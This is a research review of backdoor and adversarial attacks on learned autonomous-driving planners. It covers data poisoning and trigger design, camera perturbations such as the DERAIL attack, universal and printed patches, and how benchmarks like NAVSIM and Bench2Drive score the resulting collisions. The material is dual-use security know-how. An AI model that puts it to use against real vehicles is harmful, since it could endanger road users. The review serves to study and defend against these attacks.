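# Backdoor and adversarial attacks on end-to-end autonomous driving planners

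## Learned planners, the two kinds of attack and the measures of success

An end-to-end planner is a model trained as a single unit to turn data from a car's cameras and other sensors into a path for the car to follow, or directly into steering and speed commands. Older self-driving systems split this work among separate programs, one to detect objects, another to predict where they will go, and a third to pick a path. Engineers can test each program on its own, but errors in one program carry over to the next, and the program that picks the path has no access to the original images.

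Anyone who can influence the training of such a model, or the images that reach it, can therefore influence where the car goes. An adversarial attack changes the input to a trained model to cause a wrong output. A backdoor is a hidden rule that the model learns during training. The model drives normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears, and then it drives as the attacker wants. Researchers have tried both attacks on driving models, but their results are hard to compare without knowing how the planners work, what each attacker could do and how each study measured success.

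### From camera images to a path

The earliest end-to-end systems mapped a picture of the road directly to a steering angle. Many later ones also produce intermediate descriptions of the scene, such as lanes and nearby vehicles. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) still count these systems as end-to-end if training shapes the intermediate steps around the final driving action.

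Most recent designs begin with a neural network that converts each camera image into features, lists of numbers that summarise what appears where. A further stage projects the features from all the cameras onto one flat grid of the ground around the car, called the bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature map. Each cell describes a patch of ground at a known distance and direction from the car, which suits planning better than pixels do. Later stages get their information about the scene from this map, so a disturbance in the images that carries over into the map can also affect the planned path.

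*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD. Before it plans, UniAD uses the BEV map to track vehicles and pedestrians, mark lanes and crossings, forecast how each road user will move, and predict which patches of ground they will occupy. It gathers this information in a learned vector that represents the car itself, combines the vector with a navigation command (left, right or forward), and decodes the result into waypoints, the car's future positions. This is regression, because the network outputs the coordinates of one path. At run time UniAD also pushes the waypoints away from ground that it predicts will be occupied. This is a limited safety check, since the occupancy forecast comes from the same camera images as the path.

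*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced dense grids of occupied ground with vectors that represent lane dividers and road edges as lines and other road users as predicted tracks. A small network then regresses a single path. Penalties for coming too close to another vehicle or the road edge, or for heading against the lane, apply only during training, so nothing enforces these limits on the road.

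A known weakness of regression is that a model trained to match one recorded answer can produce a blend of several reasonable ones. A driver turning left across traffic, for example, may reasonably wait, creep forward or go. Another family of planners therefore chooses among candidates. DiffusionDrive starts with a small set of typical paths, or anchors, and refines them with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise step by step. As *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, the anchors let it shorten that process. GTRS uses a fixed vocabulary of between 4,096 and 16,384 paths, depending on the variant. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, point out that in both planners a learned component scores every candidate and the highest-scoring one is selected. No geometric check follows, so the score is the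 only safeguard between the images and the car's motion.

How a planner learns matters to an attacker as much as its architecture. Most planners learn by imitation, from recordings that pair sensor data with the path that a human or an expert program drove. These recordings contain few examples of recovery from mistakes, so a small error can take the car into situations that the training data barely cover, where errors compound. Reinforcement learning trains the model to choose actions that earn a high reward. Offline reinforcement learning does this using only a fixed log of past driving. An attacker who tampers with imitation data can falsify the demonstrated path, and one who tampers with an offline log can also falsify the rewards.

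Vision-language models, which process images and text together, are now also used as planners. One example, SimLingo, writes out some reasoning about the scene before it predicts an action. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SimLingo's driving with and without that text and found that the text helped on 14.5% of test routes, hurt on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the rest. World-model planners, a related group, learn to predict how a scene will unfold. The planner in *Adaptive-WAM* (Ang, Yang and Wang, 2026) is built on a large video generator and reads a path from the generator's internal layers without rendering the future video.

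### The two attacks in symbols

Let f be the trained planner, x its sensor input and f(x) the planned path. In an adversarial attack f stays as it is, and the attacker searches for a change δ to the input that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The loss L grows as the plan gets worse by a measure the attacker chooses, such as how far it strays from the lane. The term ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε caps it. Bouzidi and colleagues set ε at 8/255, which means that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8.

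Such a faint change can redirect a car because a neural network is differentiable, so an attacker with access to its weights can calculate how changing each pixel value would affect the loss. The attacker can then shift a very large number of pixels in the harmful direction at once. The tiny effects of these shifts add up, whereas those of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out.

A printed patch can use pixels of any colour, but it covers only part of the view and has to keep working as the car's distance and angle change. A single pattern meant for many scenes is called a universal patch.

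In a backdoor attack the attacker changes f itself. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, define a backdoor by two conditions: the correct answer on clean inputs, and the attacker's answer on inputs that carry the trigger. Driving rarely has one correct path, so for a planner it makes more sense to compare the poisoned model f_b with the model f₀ that honest training would have produced:

f_b(x) ≈ f₀(x) for ordinary inputs, and

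f_b(T(x, τ)) ≈ y* when the trigger is present.

T inserts the trigger τ into the input, and y* is the attacker's chosen behaviour, such as a sudden stop. The first condition makes a backdoor hard to find, because tests on ordinary driving check behaviour that the attacker has left unchanged. The second can hold because a model lowers its training error by learning any regularity that helps predict the answers in the data, including a link between a particular pattern and a strange manoeuvre that always accompanies it. A large network has enough capacity to learn this link alongside normal driving.

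Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples. The poisoning rate is the share of examples the attacker alters or adds. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the inputs and leaves the correct answers (the labels) as they were, so a reviewer who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. An attacker who trains the model and then gives it away doesn't need to hide changes to the data. Tran and Nguyen assume this kind of malicious provider, who controls the whole training process.

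### What the attacker can do

A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Most of the differences between studies are in when the attacker acts, what they can change, what they know, and what counts as success.

An adversarial attack happens after training, on the road or in the car's computer. A backdoor attacker normally needs access twice, first to corrupt the training and later to show the trigger. The second access may be unnecessary if the trigger occurs by itself. Partly for this reason, Tran and Nguyen chose a trigger that resembles camera sensor noise in poor light.

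How realistic an attack is depends on what the attacker can alter or control. Before training ends, an attacker might alter the images, the recorded paths that serve as labels, or the rewards in an offline log, for example through third-party annotators. Once the vehicle is on the road, the attacker might alter the camera feed, place an object at the roadside, or drive nearby cars. Changing pixels in the camera feed requires access to the vehicle's electronics, and an attacker with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. Placing an object beside the road requires no break-in, but the object has to work despite changes in weather, distance and viewing angle.

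The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attackers, who have full access to the model's weights, and black-box attackers, who do not. Bouzidi and colleagues deliberately assume white-box access, as the strongest case a defender should plan for. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it shows much less about how easily someone without that access could exploit them. Knowledge of the data is separate from knowledge of the model. In Tran and Nguyen's study, the malicious provider knows everything about the model but has never seen the private data on which customers will train it further, so it builds the poisoned examples from a public collection.

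Success is the most loosely defined of the four. The attack success rate is the share of trials that count as successful, but each study sets its own criterion. One may count any plan that changes enough, while another counts only collisions, so a plan that moves the car a metre into an empty lane would count as a success only in the first. Another measure for backdoors is the quality of driving without the trigger, since a poisoned planner that always drives badly does not meet the first condition of the definition.

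### Kinds of trigger

An overlay trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels stamped on the camera image, such as a small coloured square in a corner. An object trigger is a physical thing in the scene, such as a balloon or graffiti. A manoeuvre trigger is a pattern of movement by other vehicles, which a model can recognise only over time.

Overlays and physical objects are both called "static" triggers, but in different senses. An overlay, such as a stamped square, stays still in the image, while an object, such as a balloon tied to a post, stays still in the world, so it grows and drifts sideways in the image as the car approaches. Here a static trigger is any trigger that can be recognised from a single frame, which includes both kinds. An attacker needs access to the camera feed to add an overlay, but not to tie a balloon to a post. A square of fixed size and position is also easier for a model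 to learn than a balloon at every distance and in every light, so a high success rate with overlays is weak evidence that objects would work as well.

A manoeuvre trigger is a sequence of movements by another vehicle, such as a car ahead that brakes, speeds up and brakes again. Each frame on its own looks like ordinary traffic, so the planner has to receive a history of what other vehicles did. Some planners lack this history. Ang and colleagues' model receives the car's own past motion, but its main visual input is one current image from the front camera, so a sequence of movements by another vehicle would barely register.

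### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data, so its actions don't change the next image. The evaluator scores its path against recorded traffic. A common measure is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car, usually in a simulator, and each action changes what the cameras record next.

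Open-loop and closed-loop results often disagree. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the structure of open-loop tests, which examine the planner only in situations that a good driver got into, penalise safe alternatives to the recorded path, and leave out the reactions of other road users. Open-loop tests can also reward planners that rely on shortcuts. In about three quarters of the frames in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, the car only has to continue straight on. A model given only the car's own speed and past positions, with no camera input, matched complex planners on distance error there. A planner that relies on such a shortcut would look robust to tampered images because it makes little use of them.

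An open-loop score can overstate or understate the effect of an attack because it doesn't measure what happens after the car starts to follow a bad plan. A perturbed frame may produce a terrible plan that the car follows for only a tenth of a second before a clean frame corrects it. A mild deviation may also put the car somewhere unfamiliar and grow from there.

CARLA, one of the most widely used simulators for closed-loop tests, renders artificial towns, traffic and weather. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) used it to build *Bench2Drive*, a benchmark of 220 routes of about 150 metres each, with five routes for each of 44 situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or an obstacle blocking the lane. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time and without a violation. The driving score is the percentage of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor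 for each violation. A car that covers 90% of a route without a violation scores 90. Running one red light lowers the score to 63, and running a second lowers it to 44.1.

In the first results from Jia and colleagues, UniAD had the lowest distance error, 0.73 metres, but completed only 9.5% of the routes. A simpler planner with an error of 1.70 metres completed 26.8%. Planners have improved a great deal since. In the comparison by Ling and colleagues, UniAD completed 16.4% of the routes and their own system completed 76.2%, the best in the table. Even that system failed about a quarter of the routes without being attacked, so the damage from an attack can only be judged against the same planner's clean runs.

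### The NAVSIM score

CARLA's weakness is that its rendered streets differ from real ones. NAVSIM uses real recordings instead, but loses most of the interaction. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a test in which the planner receives real sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds, with no further images. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a cyclist rides on as before even if the car swerves towards them. Some papers call this closed-loop because the controller corrects the car's position along the way, but by the definition above it is an open-loop test, with better measures than distance.

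The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

Every part lies between 0 and 1. *FlowR2A* (2026), a paper on a newer planner, sets out the definitions in detail:

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car hits another road user and the collision counts as its fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Frontal collisions are at fault, as are collisions with something stationary and side collisions while the car straddles lanes or has left the drivable area.
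- DAC, drivable-area compliance, drops to 0 as soon as any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP, ego progress, compares the distance covered along the route with what a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene could safely achieve.
- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if at any moment the car would have an at-fault collision within about a second by holding its speed and heading.
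- C, comfort, is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within fixed bounds.

A plan with NC, DAC, TTC and C at 1 and EP at 0.8 has a bracket of 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, so its score is 11/12, or about 0.92. One at-fault collision with a vehicle sets NC to 0, which makes the whole score 0 regardless of the other terms. A near miss without contact sets only the TTC term to 0, which lowers the score to 0.5.

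The formula is lenient towards some outcomes that an attacker might want. A car that an attack stops on a clear road loses the progress term but still scores 7/12, or 0.58, if nothing else goes wrong. If the vehicle behind then runs into it, NC stays at 1, since *NAVSIM* does not treat being hit from behind as the car's fault. This original version of the score ignores red lights and gives no weight to driving against the traffic. The comfort term hardly helps, because a known flaw in its calculation gives almost every candidate path full marks, according to *FlowR2A*. The score is therefore good at detecting plans that hit something in front or leave the road, but poor at detecting dangerous braking.

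Benchmarks report PDMS as an average over many scenes, often multiplied by 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating this score by putting the averages of its parts into the formula. TransFuser, an older planner that combines cameras with a laser scanner, has an official score of 84.0, but putting its averaged parts into the formula gives about 80. The results differ because failures cluster in the same scenes, so the average of the product is not equal to the product of the averages. Estimating an attack's effect on PDMS from a table of collision and off-road rates leads to the same error.

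On the standard test set, a car that keeps its speed and heading constant scores 20.6, and the human drivers score 94.8. By January 2026, the best camera-only planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) had reached 94.6. These scores measure four-second plans made from undisturbed recordings. There is decent but indirect evidence that they carry over to real driving. Across 151 planners, *NAVSIM* found that PDMS tracked closed-loop results better than distance-based scores did, but those planners were given perfect knowledge of the scene instead of camera images.

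A second version of the benchmark closes some of the gaps. Its extended score, EPDMS, also falls to 0 if the car runs a red light or drives too far against the traffic, and it adds terms for lane keeping and for smoothness from one plan to the next. It does not penalize a failure where the human driver also failed. The new version also adds a second stage, described in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), in which the planner faces synthetic follow-up scenes generated from slightly different positions. The scenes nearest to where its first plan ended count most. This partly tests whether a planner can recover after a deviation. Guan and colleagues still rank such scores below reactive simulation as evidence of recovery, because the follow-up scenes are generated before the planner makes its first move.

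## Camera perturbations against planners that score candidate trajectories

Planners that choose among candidate paths rely on a learned score to tell safe paths from dangerous ones. In June 2026, Bouzidi and colleagues published DERAIL, an adversarial attack that alters camera images so that a dangerous path gets the highest score. They tested it on DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS, first with faint changes computed separately for each image and then with a conspicuous patch pasted onto a nearby vehicle. Because both tests used the same planners, the results show fairly directly how much damage the attack still does when the attacker has less freedom.

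### From the image to the chosen path

All four planners encode the camera images as features, assemble candidate paths, score each candidate from the features, pick the highest-scoring one, and then follow it without a safety check.

*DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups recorded human drives into 20 typical paths, which its planner fits to the scene in only two denoising steps. In training, the planner learns to match the human driver's path using only the closest candidate. For the other 19, it learns only to give them low scores. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) notes that the original planner produces poor paths alongside good ones. The successor planner uses reinforcement learning to push its candidates away from collisions, but Bouzidi and colleagues attacked the original.

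GTRS, described in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), chooses from a much larger set, which combines thousands of preset paths with 100 that a diffusion model generates for each scene. The candidates are therefore not entirely fixed, although Bouzidi and colleagues describe them that way. Performance depends heavily on the scorer. On a difficult test set, choosing at random among the generated paths gave an EPDMS of 25.6, and using a trained scorer to choose among them raised it to 36.7.

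The three versions of GTRS differ in their stock of paths and in how they score them:

- GTRS-Dense has 16,384 stock paths and predicts several separate scores for each, including collisions, road edges and progress.
- GTRS-Aug has 8,192 paths and the same kinds of score. Li and colleagues trained it on rotated camera views so that it would cope better with unfamiliar viewpoints.
- GTRS-DP, as Bouzidi and colleagues describe it, has 4,096 paths and a single score for how closely each one resembles human driving. In Li and colleagues' paper, DP is only the generator of new paths and has no scorer of its own.

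Planners that score candidates are still being developed. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes one that combines a set of road geometries with a set of speed profiles to get very densely spaced candidates, then scores them in two rounds without generating any new paths.

### Why a small shift can change the whole path

Suppose a van has stopped ahead and the planner is comparing three paths. The numbers here are invented.

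| Candidate path | Score on the clean image | Score on the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and stop behind the van | 2.10 | 2.04 |
| Continue at the same speed | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Swerve onto the verge | 1.40 | 1.41 |

No score has changed by more than 4%, but the second path now ranks first, so the car drives into the van. The planner switches completely to the second path rather than blending the two, for example by braking slightly too late.

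The margin m is the gap between the safe path's score and the dangerous path's score, here 0.10. If an altered image can move any score by at most Δ, the attacker can at best lower the safe score by Δ and raise the dangerous one by Δ. A flip is therefore possible only if 2Δ > m. Bouzidi and colleagues connect Δ to the pixel budget ε through two constants. One, L_e, limits how strongly the features respond to the pixels, and the other, L_s, limits how strongly the scores respond to the features. Together they give

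Δ ≤ L_s · L_e · ε, so a flip requires ε > m / (2 · L_s · L_e).

The inequality shows that the planner's choice cannot flip below this threshold. Bouzidi and colleagues present exceeding the threshold as enough to cause a flip, but the inequality doesn't show this, and only an experiment can settle whether a flip occurs. Their related argument that diffusion planners amplify a disturbance at each denoising step has the same limitation. It gives an upper bound on the deviation but doesn't show that any real planner gets close to it.

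They also argue that a larger set of candidate paths makes it easier to change which path the planner chooses, because more candidates score close to the winner. But many of those candidates are nearly identical to the chosen path, and switching to a path ten centimetres to the left is harmless. The relevant margin is the one between the chosen path and the highest-scoring dangerous path. The experiments don't show a simple effect of size either, since GTRS-Dense has the largest set and had the fewest collisions under the per-frame attack.

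The planner selects the trajectory with the highest score, and most tiny pixel changes don't alter that selection, so the attacker can't use it to tell which pixels to change. For the GTRS planners, DERAIL therefore uses an average of all the predefined trajectories, weighted by their scores. This average shifts smoothly as the pixels change, so the attacker can tell which changes bring the planner closer to selecting a different trajectory.

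### Aiming at dangerous driving

The most obvious way to attack a planner is to increase the error it was trained to reduce, but this can be done without causing any danger. The error usually combines several things, such as distance from the human driver's path, mistakes in the map of the road and missed vehicles. An attack can therefore increase it by corrupting the map of a side street, or by switching the car from one safe path to another.

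DERAIL pushes the planner towards three kinds of dangerous plan: driving on regardless of what is ahead, drifting sideways towards the road edge or another lane, and changing speed abruptly, such as by braking suddenly. It measures all three from the planner's own output, so unlike an attack that increases the training error, it doesn't require the attacker to know the correct path.

Bouzidi and colleagues removed each aim in turn. This test appears to have used 79 scenes, since the published percentages are all multiples of 1/79. Removing the first aim cut the collision rate from 63.3% to 40.5% for DiffusionDrive and from 48.7% to 17.7% for GTRS-Dense. Without the sideways aim, DiffusionDrive left the road in 3.8% of scenes instead of 40.5%. Removing the braking aim hardly changed DiffusionDrive's collision rate and raised GTRS-Dense's to 57.0%.

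That last result is weak evidence of how dangerous sudden braking is, because all these tests use NAVSIM, which does not penalize the car for being hit from behind.

Attacks of equal strength had very different effects depending on what they optimised. With the same perturbation budget on the same camera, an attack that maximised the ordinary training error raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.0% to 9.1%. DP-Attacker, an earlier attack on diffusion-based controllers that also maximises a training error, raised it to 21.0%, and DERAIL raised it to 38.4%. An attack that only maximised the difference between the image features and the originals left the collision rate at 1.0%. Evidently, a planner can tolerate considerable damage to its features if the damage doesn't favour a dangerous path. On GTRS-Dense, none of the three attacks other than DERAIL raised the collision rate by more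 than about 0.1 percentage points.

To explain the gap, Bouzidi and colleagues compared gradients, which give the direction to change the pixels so that some quantity rises fastest. They built a separate measure of collision and checked how closely each attack's gradient matched the direction of that measure's gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. DERAIL averaged 0.354 on one driving log (a continuous recording of a drive) and 0.502 on another, while DP-Attacker averaged −0.017 and −0.065.

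An image has so many pixels that two unrelated directions almost always score close to 0, so 0.354 is a strong match. This is good evidence that DERAIL does better because it aims its changes at causing collisions. But the evidence covers only two logs and is not fully independent, since the same team designed both the attack and the collision measure. An attack that scores near 0 can still cause crashes, as DP-Attacker did in about a fifth of DiffusionDrive's scenes.

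### Results for the strongest attacker

The table gives collision rates for the two main tests. In the per-frame test, the attacker has the planner's weights, controls the feed from the front camera and computes a new perturbation for every image within a budget of 8/255. In the patch test, the attacker still has the weights but can only place one pattern on a vehicle near the car.

| Planner | Per-frame test: clean | Per-frame test: DERAIL | Patch test: clean | Patch test: random pattern | Patch test: DERAIL |
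|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Under the per-frame attack, GTRS-DP also drove off the road in 60.4% of scenes, up from 3.5%, and its average PDMS fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The DERAIL paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as a collision rate, but its results table lists it as the off-road rate.

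GTRS-Dense held up best, and Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to its several separate safety scores. Those scores can't be the whole explanation, because GTRS-Aug has the same kinds of score and did much worse. The attack on these planners also targeted the score for resemblance to human driving, and might have caused more damage if it had targeted the safety scores directly.

Even a much fainter change, with a budget of only 2/255, raised GTRS-Aug's collision rate from 11.4% to 30.4% in the set of 79 scenes. The rate reached 50.6% at 8/255 and levelled off at 54.4% for larger budgets. In a smaller test, altering just one side camera made DiffusionDrive collide in about 41% of scenes, nearly as many as the 44.3% for the front camera. GTRS-DP depended more on the front view, colliding in 54.1% of scenes when the front camera was altered, 25.4% for the left and 18.9% for the right.

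These figures describe a worst case, and the attack as tested was too slow to run live. Bouzidi and colleagues report two to five minutes of computing per driving log on one graphics processor. Their test set has roughly 22 to 37 usable scenes per log, so each image took several seconds or more. Liao and colleagues report that DiffusionDrive runs at 45 frames per second, so the car would have left the scene long before the altered image was ready.

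NAVSIM also requires only one plan per scene, so the attacker has to fool the planner just once. The collision rates therefore can't show whether a car would recover or end up in more danger if it kept receiving altered images.

The scenes are also harder than ordinary driving, because *NAVSIM* excludes those in which a car could do well by holding its speed and heading. Across the unfiltered recordings, that rule scores 79% on the benchmark's measure. An attack at a random moment of driving would therefore probably do less harm than the table suggests.

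Before any attack, GTRS collided in 7.9% of scenes in the DERAIL per-frame test but only 0.7% in the patch test, so the two tests must have differed in their scenes, their settings or both. In Li and colleagues' tests on difficult real scenes, a version of GTRS-Dense with the same type of image encoder scored 98.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Part of the fall for GTRS between the DERAIL per-frame test and the patch test could therefore come from the change of test. Comparing the two is still informative, particularly for DiffusionDrive, whose clean rates are close.

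Bouzidi and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 100% for the per-frame attack on all four planners. This tells us very little, because they count any drop below the clean score as a success. The published rates match whole numbers of successes out of 70, or out of 67 for the patches, which suggests that they compared average scores for entire logs. By this standard, DP-Attacker succeeded against GTRS-Dense 86% of the time, even though the collision rate fell from 7.9% to 7.5%.

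### One pattern for many scenes

An intermediate attack, between the two tests in the table, computes a single faint change in advance and adds it to every image. This still requires control of the camera feed but no computing during the drive. In the smaller test also used for the side cameras, the single change made DiffusionDrive collide in 34.7% of scenes, compared with 44.3% when the attacker tailored the change to each image. For GTRS-DP the rates were 44.7% and 54.1%. The single change was much less effective against GTRS-Dense, which collided in 15.2% of scenes, compared with 37.3% under the tailored attack and 11.1% with no attack.

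For DiffusionDrive, having to reuse one pattern seems to weaken the attack relatively little. Most of the drop to 13.6% appears to come from confining the pattern to a patch. The contrast is even clearer for GTRS-DP, where a single faint change over the whole image was highly effective but the patch had almost no effect. A planner's weakness against the strongest attacker therefore does not reliably predict its weakness against one who can only alter an object on the road.

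In the patch test, Bouzidi and colleagues used only scenes with a vehicle five to ten metres away and pasted the pattern onto the nearest vehicle, at half its apparent height and width. DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 13.6% with the optimised pattern and 2.2% with the random pattern, which covered the same area. This difference largely rules out the possibility that the patch caused DiffusionDrive's crashes simply by hiding part of the vehicle. Fewer kinds of failure increased than in the per-frame test. Plans that came dangerously close to another road user rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, but DiffusionDrive did not leave the road more often.

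The patch was less universal than its name implies, because the team optimised a separate patch for each log, tested it on the scenes from that log and averaged the results. The results therefore don't show how well a patch would work on a road the attacker had not used to design it.

Bouzidi and colleagues also pasted their patches into the images rather than printing them. A pasted patch keeps its exact colours and always faces the camera squarely, while a real one would have to work despite printing, glare, dirt and the curve of the bodywork. I think the result makes a physical attack on DiffusionDrive plausible enough to test, which is a weaker claim than the paper's description of the patches as a realistic threat. The 13.6% figure is probably too high an estimate of a physical attack's effect.

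The paper also presents results for a single log, where DERAIL's patch had a 100% success rate on every planner. The percentages imply that this log supplied only 12 scenes, so each collision changes the collision rate by about eight percentage points. With the patch, collisions rose from two to four on DiffusionDrive and from one to four on GTRS-Dense. The random pattern also had a 100% success rate on GTRS-Aug, where collisions stayed at two. It added one collision on DiffusionDrive, although the paper's text says that random patterns left collision rates unchanged on all the planners.

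### Attacking a planner without its weights

All the results so far assume access to the weights of the planner under attack. To test attacks without that access, Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a single faint camera perturbation on one planner and applied it unchanged to the others. They report almost no effect when perturbations were transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners.

Attacks partly transferred between planners in the GTRS family. A perturbation designed for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised its collisions from five to eight in 79 scenes (counts calculated from percentages). One designed for GTRS-Dense raised GTRS-DP's collisions from four to nine. The transferred perturbation was much weaker on GTRS-Dense than one designed for that planner, which caused 16 collisions. Differences of three to five collisions are too small to firmly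 establish which planner is the better source for an attack.

The partial transfer probably occurs because the GTRS planners share an image encoder and prepare their images in the same way, so a perturbation that misleads the encoder in one is likely to mislead it in another. Bouzidi and colleagues add that DiffusionDrive receives images with a quarter as many pixels, which would distort a pattern designed for GTRS. Elsewhere in their appendix, they give the same image size for both, so the role of resolution is unclear.

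The weak transfer is mildly reassuring for a carmaker that keeps its planner's weights secret, but less so if the planner uses a publicly available encoder. The team optimised each perturbation against only one planner, so the test doesn't rule out perturbations that work on several.

### Older models without a scoring stage

Bouzidi and colleagues treat the scoring stage as the planners' weak point. Their experiments show that scoring planners are vulnerable, but they did not test a planner that regresses a single path, so they cannot establish whether scoring makes planners more vulnerable than other designs.

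*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in a journal in 2024) provides some evidence on regression. It attacks three older networks that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration: CILRS and CILR, which learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, and MotionTransformer, which learned from real recordings. None of them ranks candidate paths, so an attack cannot make them pick a different candidate.

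UniAda computes one faint perturbation for each video and adds it to every frame. Zhang and colleagues used 14 short videos of 15 to 66 frames each, half from CARLA and half from real roads. The perturbation budget was 2/255 for the simulated videos and 5/255 for the real ones, both below DERAIL's usual 8/255. They had full access to each model's weights and tried to make it steer right and accelerate at the same time.

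When an attack tries to increase steering and acceleration errors together, the easier aim can dominate. In one example, the acceleration error grew quickly while the steering barely changed. UniAda therefore keeps shifting weight towards whichever aim is lagging. On CILRS, this raised the average steering error from 22.2° with equal weights to 29.2°. Attacking steering alone gave 23.7°, so the two aims seem to reinforce each other.

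The average speed error on CILRS was 22.3 km/h, and the results for CILR were similar. Errors were much smaller on MotionTransformer, averaging 3.5° and 11.0 km/h. This model also receives data on how the image moves between frames, which Zhang and colleagues did not alter, and this may have protected it. But it was the only model they tested on the real videos, so the videos or the model's other features could equally explain the difference.

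A faint, reusable change to the camera image can badly mislead a model that has no scoring stage. Steering error in degrees can't be compared directly with collision rates, so finding out whether scoring makes a planner more vulnerable would require attacking both designs with the same encoder, perturbation budget and scenes.

Zhang and colleagues also found weak transfer between CILRS and CILR, although CILR differs mainly in lacking an output that predicts speed. As in the DERAIL patch test, they optimised each perturbation on the same images they used to measure its effect. Their tests were also open-loop.

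## Attacks on complete driving agents in closed-loop simulation

Other software turns the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands, sometimes after checking it against the route. A fraction of a second later, the planner receives a new image and plans again. The open-loop results for DERAIL and UniAda do not cover these steps.

A driving agent consists of the planner, its controller and any extra rules. Researchers have attacked complete agents in simulation with printed patches, interference aimed at the cameras, and other vehicles that drive awkwardly.

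### How an error fades or grows

Many planners output waypoints, which a PID controller converts into commands. The controller combines the car's current deviation from the waypoints, the deviation accumulated over recent steps, and how fast that deviation is changing. Because the commands depend partly on recent history, a false path that lasts only a few frames may have little effect on the wheels. Some agents also have fixed rules that replace the planner's output when it looks implausible.

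Planning again many times a second can help or hurt. Suppose that e is the car's distance from its proper position, that a fraction r of this error remains after each planning step, and that an attack adds a push b:

e_next = r · e + b.

In a hypothetical case where the error is multiplied by r = 0.8 at each step and the attack adds 5 cm per step, the error levels off at 5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25 cm. At 20 steps per second, it almost vanishes within a second of the attack ending. With r = 1.1, a single push of 5 cm grows to about 87 cm in 30 steps. A value of r above 1 is plausible in positions that the training data barely cover.

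### Printed patches against three agents

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for agents that drive in the CARLA simulator. They left the agents' code unchanged in the main tests. Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, predict waypoints, but if these point too far away from the next GPS point on the route, the agent steers towards that point instead. The third, Rails, predicts steering and speed commands directly and does not use GPS points.

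The attacker has the weights of the network that processes the camera images, but no access to the controller, the rules or the GPS signal. They can place a printed pattern somewhere public but can't change it afterwards. The tests used a straight road and a right turn in one of CARLA's towns, where all three agents normally drive without a violation. For each agent and location, the team drove through several times to collect images, then optimised a pattern on them.

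| Agent | Patch meant to stop the car | Patch meant to steer the car | Steering patch with the rules switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stops | Overruled | Car leaves its lane |
| NEAT | Car stops | Overruled | Car still makes the turn |
| Rails | Car stops | No reported test | No reported test |

The stopping patch covered 4 m² and worked on all three agents. Three runs on TCP gave the same result. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting. This is a case study with few trials, so it has no overall success rate to compare with DERAIL's collision rates.

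The steering attacks used two patches of 6 m² each, meant to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and to keep it going straight at the turn. At first every attempt failed. The patches changed the direction of TCP's waypoints but hardly affected the steering commands. When the team switched off TCP's rules, the same attack pushed the car out of its lane. This is strong evidence that the rules had protected the car, because nothing else about the agent had changed.

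NEAT still made the turn with its rules off, and Wong and colleagues think its PID controller is the likely reason. They also replaced the predicted direction with a constant false one. The rules blocked this too, but with the rules off, the controller passed it on and the car left its lane. The patch's effect on NEAT was therefore probably too weak or too brief to get through the controller.

The rules did not prevent the stops because, as Wong and colleagues describe them, they check where the car is heading, and a car that brakes on its route is still heading the right way. A stopped car may also stay stopped because its view of the patch doesn't change, whereas swerving changes the viewing angle and soon takes the car past the patch.

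For TCP, the team calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations. However, earlier research found that such rules can cause driving errors when there is no attack. There is no steering result for Rails, the only one of the three agents without GPS points, so it's unclear how well the attack would work against an agent that never had this protection.

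The patches were somewhat idealised. The team turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so sun and shade didn't alter the printed colours. A patch optimised without regard to lighting failed, so real daylight could be a serious obstacle.

### A patch that changes as the car responds

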